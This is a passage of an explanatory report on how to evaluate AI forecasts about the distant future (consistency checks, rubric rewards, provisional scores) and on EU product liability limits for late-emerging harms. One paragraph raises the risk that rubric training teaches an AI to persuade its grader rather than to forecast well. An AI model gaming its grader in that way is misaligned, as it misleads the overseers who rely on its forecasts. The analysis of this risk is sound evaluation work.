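An overseer can also look for contradictions among an AI's forecasts as soon as it makes them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasters based on eight language models with ten kinds of check. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Another check uses conditional probabilities:

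P(lasts 25 years) × P(lasts 50 years, if it lasts 25) = P(lasts 50 years)

The researchers measured how serious a contradiction is by calculating the guaranteed profit a gambler could make betting against the forecaster. Suppose an AI gives the coating a 60% chance of lasting and a 50% chance of not lasting. If it bet on those beliefs, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coating lasts and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A gambler could sell it both tickets for $1.10 and would pay out only $1 whether or not the coating lasts.

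The forecasters with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Other checks were much less informative. For the check that the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The questions all resolved within a few months in 2024. Some of the correlation probably arose because stronger models did better on both measures.

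Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts passed more of the consistency checks the system targeted, but they didn't reliably improve on the other checks or on accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks, even though its answers give no information about the outcomes.

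A forecaster can also be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Suppose the coating's real chance of lasting 50 years is 30%:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the coating lasts 50 years | 90% | 35% |
| Chance that it doesn't | 10% | 75% |
| Total | 100% | 110% |
| Expected Brier score for the first forecast | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Only Forecaster B contradicts itself, but an agency would be much better off listening to it.

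An overseer can also check whether an AI's forecasts for different periods are consistent. The chance that a coating has failed can't be lower after 25 years than after five. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of failure within five years implies a 41% chance within 25, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people who gave a five-year risk of at least 10% raised it for longer periods by less than this formula requires. An AI that departs from the formula hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the risk may change as a coating ages, but the overseer should ask it to explain the departure.

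### Grading the reasoning

Developers can also reward an AI for how it reached its forecast. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each stage of the forecaster's research against a rubric. Without knowing the outcome, the grader judged whether the forecaster had searched for the right information, checked its sources, considered competing scenarios, justified its probability and kept accurate notes. Serious faults, such as inventing a fact, earned the lowest possible reward.

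The researchers started with a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6. They first trained it to summarise its findings regularly and continue from the summary, then trained it with the rubric. They tested it on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 from the prediction market Polymarket. The table shows Brier scores:

| | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After training to summarise | 0.192 | 0.162 |
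| After training with the rubric as well | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5, a larger model from OpenAI | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

These results are strong for a training method that never used an outcome, but they depended on how the researchers applied the rubric. When they gave the original model a single grade for its whole research process, without the summaries, training with the same algorithm barely changed its ForecastBench score, which ended at 0.197. On Polymarket, the share of outcomes it predicted correctly fell from 70% to 65%. A different algorithm improved the model's ForecastBench score to 0.179 without the summaries.

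The researchers know that the rubric helped because all of these questions resolved quickly and they could check the outcomes. A developer could apply the same rubric to a 50-year forecast today, but would have no outcome to confirm that it helped. The paper also reports that, in an earlier sample of 150 attempts by leading AI systems, forecasts based on faulty reasoning were correct about as often as the others. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. The finding also suggests that the faults they looked for may have had little effect on accuracy, at least in that sample.

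Training on a rubric could also teach an AI to persuade its grader. The rubric-trained models wrote 14 to 24% more than before, which may mean they were more thorough or had learned what the grader rewarded. The grader could see the AI's searches and sources, so it would be harder to fool than someone who read only the final memo. But an AI can get a high grade for a bad forecast without faking anything. A grader that relied on the tests the AAA backsheets had passed would probably have given a high grade to a careful case for them that cited those tests.

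To reduce this risk, developers could have experts in the subject grade some of the arguments, and reward the AI for proposing a test that could prove it wrong. They could also check whether forecasts with higher-graded arguments are still more accurate as the AI gets better at earning high grades. For now, they can run this check only on forecasts that resolve soon.

### What each score can certify

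| Score | What a good result supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of short-range forecasts | The AI is good at similar short-range questions | Its skill lasts for decades |
| Chained forecasts | The AI anticipates how its own forecasts will change | The forecasts are close to the truth, until an outcome arrives |
| Surrogate index | Early results resemble those that led to good outcomes before | The product has no effects that the early measurements miss |
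| Self-resolving market | The forecast agrees with what later participants believed | The participants' shared beliefs are right |
| Consistency checks | The tested probabilities don't contradict one another | Any of the probabilities is right |
| Rubric | The grader found the research and reasoning sound | The conclusion is true |

A new coating with a hidden weakness could do well on all six. The AI that recommends it might have an excellent short-range record, repeat the same forecast every year, and support it with good early measurements and a careful argument, and other AIs might agree. An agency shouldn't count these as six independent pieces of evidence, because one overlooked failure mode could explain every good result.

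Bad results are often more informative than good ones. If an AI's probabilities contradict one another, at least one of them must be wrong. An invented test result is a good reason to reject an argument. A sudden change in a yearly forecast should prompt someone to find out what the AI has learned.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system for recording forecasts by people and AIs. It would score claims about 2050 using early proxies, comparisons between forecasters and payments in stages. It would label these scores as provisional and store them separately from observed outcomes. An agency should do the same, so that nobody in 2040 mistakes a long series of good provisional scores for evidence that the coating has performed well.

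Keeping both kinds of record would also help researchers learn which provisional scores deserve trust. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can see whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate over about four years. ForecastBench's first ten-year questions will allow a longer test in 2034, if developers save their models' forecasts and provisional scores until then.

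## Who is liable when harm appears decades later

By the time a long-range prediction proves wrong, the people it harmed may have lost their right to compensation, or the company responsible may have closed. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the European Union's main rules on liability for defective products. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Most claims expire after 10 years, and claims for injuries that are slow to emerge expire after 25. A company could therefore sell a product based on a 50-year prediction and face no liability under the directive for at least the last 25 of those years.

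### What the directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect. The directive's recitals distinguish safety from fitness for use. A solar panel that produces too little electricity isn't defective in this sense, but one that gives people electric shocks is. Courts should also consider how long a product was expected to last, so an advertised life of 30 years could help someone injured by the product in its eighth year.

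Only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not for the defective product itself or for property used only for work. They can't claim for a purely financial loss, although someone who can't work because of an injury can claim lost income. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and national laws can't cap the amount.

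Three time limits apply:

- **Three years** from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company that is liable.
- **Ten years** from when the company placed that particular item on the market. This is the *long-stop period*, after which a claim expires even if the harm has only just appeared. Time in a wholesaler's warehouse counts.
- **Twenty-five years** from the same date, if the claimant couldn't sue within 10 years because the injury was slow to emerge.

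A substantial modification starts a new long-stop period. An AI system can be substantially modified by an update or by its own continued learning, but ordinary updates don't start a new period.

### A solar panel that cracks too soon

Suppose an AI system predicts that a new backsheet for solar panels will last 30 years. A manufacturer places panels with this backsheet on the market in 2030, and a family installs some on their roof. The backsheets crack much sooner than predicted.

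| What happens | Can the owner claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| 2036: the cracked panels stop working | No, because the only damage is to the product itself |
| 2036: an electrical arc from a panel burns part of the house | Yes |
| 2042: an arc burns part of the house | No, because the 10 years have passed |
| 2042: a panel gives someone a severe shock | Probably not |
| Any year: a fire destroys a solar company's equipment | No, because the owner is a company |

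The 25-year period probably doesn't cover the shock in 2042. The recitals reserve that period for injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge "according to medical evidence", and this injury was immediate, even though the backsheet took 12 years to fail.

The directive would also have done little to help owners of panels with AAA backsheets, since only a warranty or another contract could cover the cost of new panels.

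### An implant that harms slowly

The rules give patients more time to sue when an illness develops slowly. Suppose an AI system predicts that the plastic in a new hip implant won't shed harmful particles within 30 years. A patient receives an implant that the manufacturer placed on the market in 2030. It sheds particles that gradually damage the bone, and the patient first feels pain in 2046. If a doctor traces the pain to the implant in 2047, the patient has until 2050 to sue. But if the pain doesn't start until 2056, the claim will already have expired in 2055.

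Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, warns that 25 years may be too short for some diseases. That period would have been enough for most of the cancers that diethylstilbestrol caused in young women, but mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often appears 30 to 50 years after exposure.

Patients whose illness worsens gradually also need to know when the three years begin. On March 26, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered this for the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) describes the case of a French woman known as LF, who received a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine in 2003, developed symptoms in 2004 and was diagnosed by 2008. She attributed her illness, a rare muscle disorder, to aluminium in the vaccine. By Tulibacka's account, she applied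 to a compensation scheme 11 years after her first symptoms and sued three years after applying. The scheme had rejected her claim because it found no causal link.

Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the court, had sided with LF on the time limits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), Medina argued that the time for bringing a claim should start to run only when a progressive illness stops developing, and that an unconditional 10-year limit would violate the fundamental rights of patients with such illnesses.

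MHC's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* (2026) explains that the three-year period for suing starts once the harm has clearly appeared and can be linked to the product, even if it is still getting worse. The judges upheld the 10-year long-stop period because people with a progressive illness can normally sue within that time. They distinguished these cases from latent illness, which may show no signs for many years. The European Court of Human Rights had earlier ruled that Switzerland violated the right to a court by applying a 10-year limit to a latent asbestos disease.

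The new directive keeps the three-year rule almost unchanged, so courts will probably read it the same way. Global Relay's *What the ECJ’s landmark ruling on defective products liability means* considers the reasoning relevant to medical devices as well. If a patient's hip starts to hurt in 2035 and a doctor blames the implant, the patient could lose the claim in 2038 by waiting to see how bad the damage becomes.

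The judges also confirmed that victims can bring separate claims under national law if a manufacturer was at fault, for example by continuing to sell a product it knew was dangerous. France allows more time for such claims, but the claimant must prove that someone acted wrongly, perhaps decades earlier.

### Is a prediction a product?

The patient can sue the implant's manufacturer without mentioning AI, because the manufacturer is liable for an unsafe implant no matter who or what predicted it would be safe. It is less clear whether the patient could also sue the AI's developer.

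The recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers, even if customers use the system only over the internet. But they do not count information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied a similar distinction to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. A developer could argue that a report predicting an implant's lifetime is also just information.

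The patient could reply that the defective product is the software, which produced a dangerous answer when someone used it as intended. The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and its recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A developer that sells an AI system to detect unsafe implants is more like a smoke alarm maker than a newspaper publisher. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that an engineer asked for an opinion. It would be strongest for software that runs with the implant and shows the patient whether the implant is wearing out, since the directive treats digital services built into a product as components.

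Even if the developer is liable, its long-stop period may end before the panel maker's. If the developer placed the AI system on the market in 2027 and never substantially modified it, most claims against the developer would expire in 2037, and those against the panel maker in 2040.

### Proving that the product was defective

Most patients have no access to a manufacturer's test results or AI records. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The order can require the manufacturer to compile new documents from its records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

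Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, they presume it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty, even after disclosure, needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Under the recitals, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works. The manufacturer can challenge all of these presumptions with evidence.

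A court may also find an implant defective because others from the same production series were. In a 2015 case about possibly defective pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that manufacturers could be liable for the cost of replacement surgery. This matters for long-range predictions because patients can act on the first failures in a series without waiting for their own implants to fail.

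### Could an AI have discovered the defect?

A manufacturer can avoid liability under Article 11 by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is particularly useful against late claims, because failures that take decades to appear are often ones nobody anticipated. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge "accessible" at the time, whether or not the manufacturer had it.

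AI makes this standard harder to apply. Suppose the implant's manufacturer proves that no research published by 2030 had linked its plastic to bone damage. The patient's lawyers then give the company's 2030 test data to an AI model that was on sale that year, and the model identifies the danger. The patient can argue that the defect was discoverable, because the manufacturer had the data and could have bought the model. The manufacturer can reply that a model's suggestion isn't scientific knowledge, and that the lawyers knew which answer they were looking for. A model that lists 200 possible weaknesses for every implant will sometimes name the right one by luck.

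No EU court appears to have ruled on this question. A fair test would give a preserved copy of the model the original data, ask it a neutral question many times, and repeat the process for implants that turned out to be safe. If the model warned of bone damage in 80 of 100 runs for the harmful implant and 5 of 100 for safe ones, that would be good evidence that the model could have found the defect. If the figures were 80 and 75, the manufacturer would have learned almost nothing from the warning. The patient's case would be stronger if a laboratory test available in 2030 could have confirmed the warning.

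A model that its developer kept private should not count, because the manufacturer had no access to it. In a 1997 case about this defence, another Advocate General gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about it.

A model released in 2045 can't show what was discoverable in 2030. But the directive extends the defence's timeframe for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to supply software updates counts as control. A court might therefore judge a hip implant with updatable sensors by the knowledge available in 2045, but a simple plastic one by the knowledge available in 2030. This gives companies that sell connected products good reason to recheck their old safety predictions with newer AI models.

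Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest, and can keep broader exceptions that already exist. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence entirely.

### Records that expire before the claims

A court needs the original records to test what an AI could have discovered or to find out why it made a wrong prediction. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to keep some of these records. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* covers technical documents, and Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers logs, the automatic records of a system's operation. Organisations that use the systems must also keep logs for at least six months, according to AAI Institute's *Record keeping*. The EU's medical device rules set a longer period for implants.

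| Record or claim | Minimum period for records, or time limit for claims |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system | 6 months |
| Technical documents for a high-risk AI system | 10 years after the system enters the market |
| Technical documents for an implant | 15 years after the last one enters the market |
| Most product liability claims | 10 years after the individual item enters the market |
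| Claims for slow-emerging injuries | 25 years after the individual item enters the market |

Suppose a high-risk AI system enters the market in 2028, and a manufacturer uses it in 2036 to assess an implant that it sells until 2040. The developer can discard its technical documents in 2038, 27 years before the last patients' claims expire. Logs kept for only six months might be deleted before the first operation. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which could mean decades for one that makes 30-year predictions, but it doesn't specify how long. The duty to disclose evidence doesn't help if a company has already lawfully deleted the records.

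The AI Act's record-keeping duties may not cover either prediction. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components of products and of critical infrastructure among high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrows the definition of a safety component to systems whose developers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant only for purposes such as improving performance or checking quality where safety isn't involved. A system sold to help panel makers set their warranties would probably be exempt. The implant system has a clearer safety purpose, but its developer could argue that a design tool is not a component of the implant.

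The same regulation, adopted on July 8, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group.

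### The dispute over new AI liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people to prove fault when an AI system harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Kokalari also accused supporters of demanding more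 regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said the Commission had supported the proposal, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already cover some of the same issues.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also defended the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents. But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, notes that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. The product liability directive fills only part of this gap, since companies can't claim under it and individuals can't recover purely financial losses.

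However, reviving the 2022 text would do little for people harmed by a wrong lifetime prediction. Its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision. That would exclude a case in which an engineer approves a backsheet after reading an AI's forecast. The proposal also left time limits to national law. A new law could address both problems, but it would have to go further than the 2022 proposal.

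### When the manufacturer no longer exists

A right to compensation is worth little if nobody is left to pay. If 3% of companies closed each year, 74% would survive for 10 years, 47% for 25 years and 22% for 50.

The directive reduces this risk by making several companies liable for the same harm. The panel maker must pay for injuries that a defective backsheet causes, even if the backsheet's maker is bankrupt. If a product comes from outside the EU, its importer is liable too. A shop or other distributor can become liable if it can't identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

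If all of these companies have closed, member states may use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but the directive doesn't require them to. The United Kingdom set one up in 2014 for people with mesothelioma who can't trace a former employer or its insurer. Insurers pay for it through a levy, so current companies share the cost of harm caused by companies that have disappeared. Victims may still have to show what caused their illness, as LF's failed application shows.

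*Compulsory insurance* secures money before anyone is harmed. The product liability directive doesn't require it. The EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size, but don't set an amount. Cover matters for implants because their makers can go into liquidation, as the French company that made PIP breast implants did in 2010 after inspectors found that it had used unapproved silicone.

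Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If an implant maker closes in 2040 and stops paying premiums, such a policy won't cover a claim from a patient who falls ill in 2046.

France has solved this problem for most buildings. Builders are liable for 10 years after the owner accepts the work if a defect threatens the structure or makes the building unfit for its purpose. Since a 1978 law, most builders have had to buy insurance that covers the whole 10 years, even if they later go out of business. Owners must usually also have a policy that pays for repairs before anyone settles who was at fault. This system covers damage to the building itself, whereas the product liability directive does not cover damage to the product itself. But the French system lasts only 10 years, and road infrastructure is exempt from the duty to insure, so it would not secure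 a 50-year promise about a bridge coating.

A *bond* or deposit sets aside money that a regulator or buyer can use if the company fails to pay. EU law requires landfill operators to provide financial security and to charge enough for waste disposal to cover at least 30 years of care after a site closes.

Bonds work less well when a whole design might fail. Suppose replacing a panel costs €100, each panel has a 5% chance of needing replacement after 25 years, and deposits earn 2% interest. A deposit of about €3 per panel covers the expected cost, and for a million panels the fund would grow to €5 million. But if a hidden weakness in the backsheets makes every panel fail, replacing them will cost €100 million. An insurer that covers many unrelated products can absorb that loss more easily than a fund for one design.

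### How long should liability last?

Companies and their insurers have good reasons to want a cut-off. Witnesses die, records disappear, and an insurer can't easily price a risk that never ends. According to the recitals, products also age and safety standards rise, so a court in 2060 might judge a 2030 implant too harshly. Tulibacka adds that a cut-off lets companies close their books and encourages them to develop new products. Patients would also suffer if unlimited liability kept a useful implant off the market.

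The main argument for longer liability is that an uncompensated patient bears the whole loss from a mistake that the manufacturer was better able to prevent. A short period also rewards manufacturers for delaying failures instead of preventing them. A manufacturer choosing between a plastic that may fail in year eight and one that may fail in year 15 saves money by choosing the second, even if it is equally dangerous and fails more often.

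Longer liability is a weak deterrent on its own, though. A company that discounts future costs by 7% a year counts a €10 million payment due in 10 years as €5.1 million today, and the same payment due in 30 years as €1.3 million. Its managers may also expect to have left by then. An insurance premium or deposit affects their decisions now, and a careful insurer would charge more for a product if the only evidence that it will last is an AI's prediction.

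The case for a longer period is therefore strongest when a company makes a specific claim about a product's lifetime and profits from it. A manufacturer that advertises a 30-year implant can foresee legal claims in the implant's 28th year, and it could keep records and buy insurance for those 30 years. A shorter period is easier to defend for products sold without such a promise.

The directive covers only individuals, so the road agency can't use it, but the agency can negotiate similar terms. It could hold back part of the coating's price in a protected account and release it in stages as the bridge passes inspections after 10, 20 and 30 years. The supplier would then lose money if the coating failed early, and the agency would have some money for repairs even if the supplier had gone out of business.
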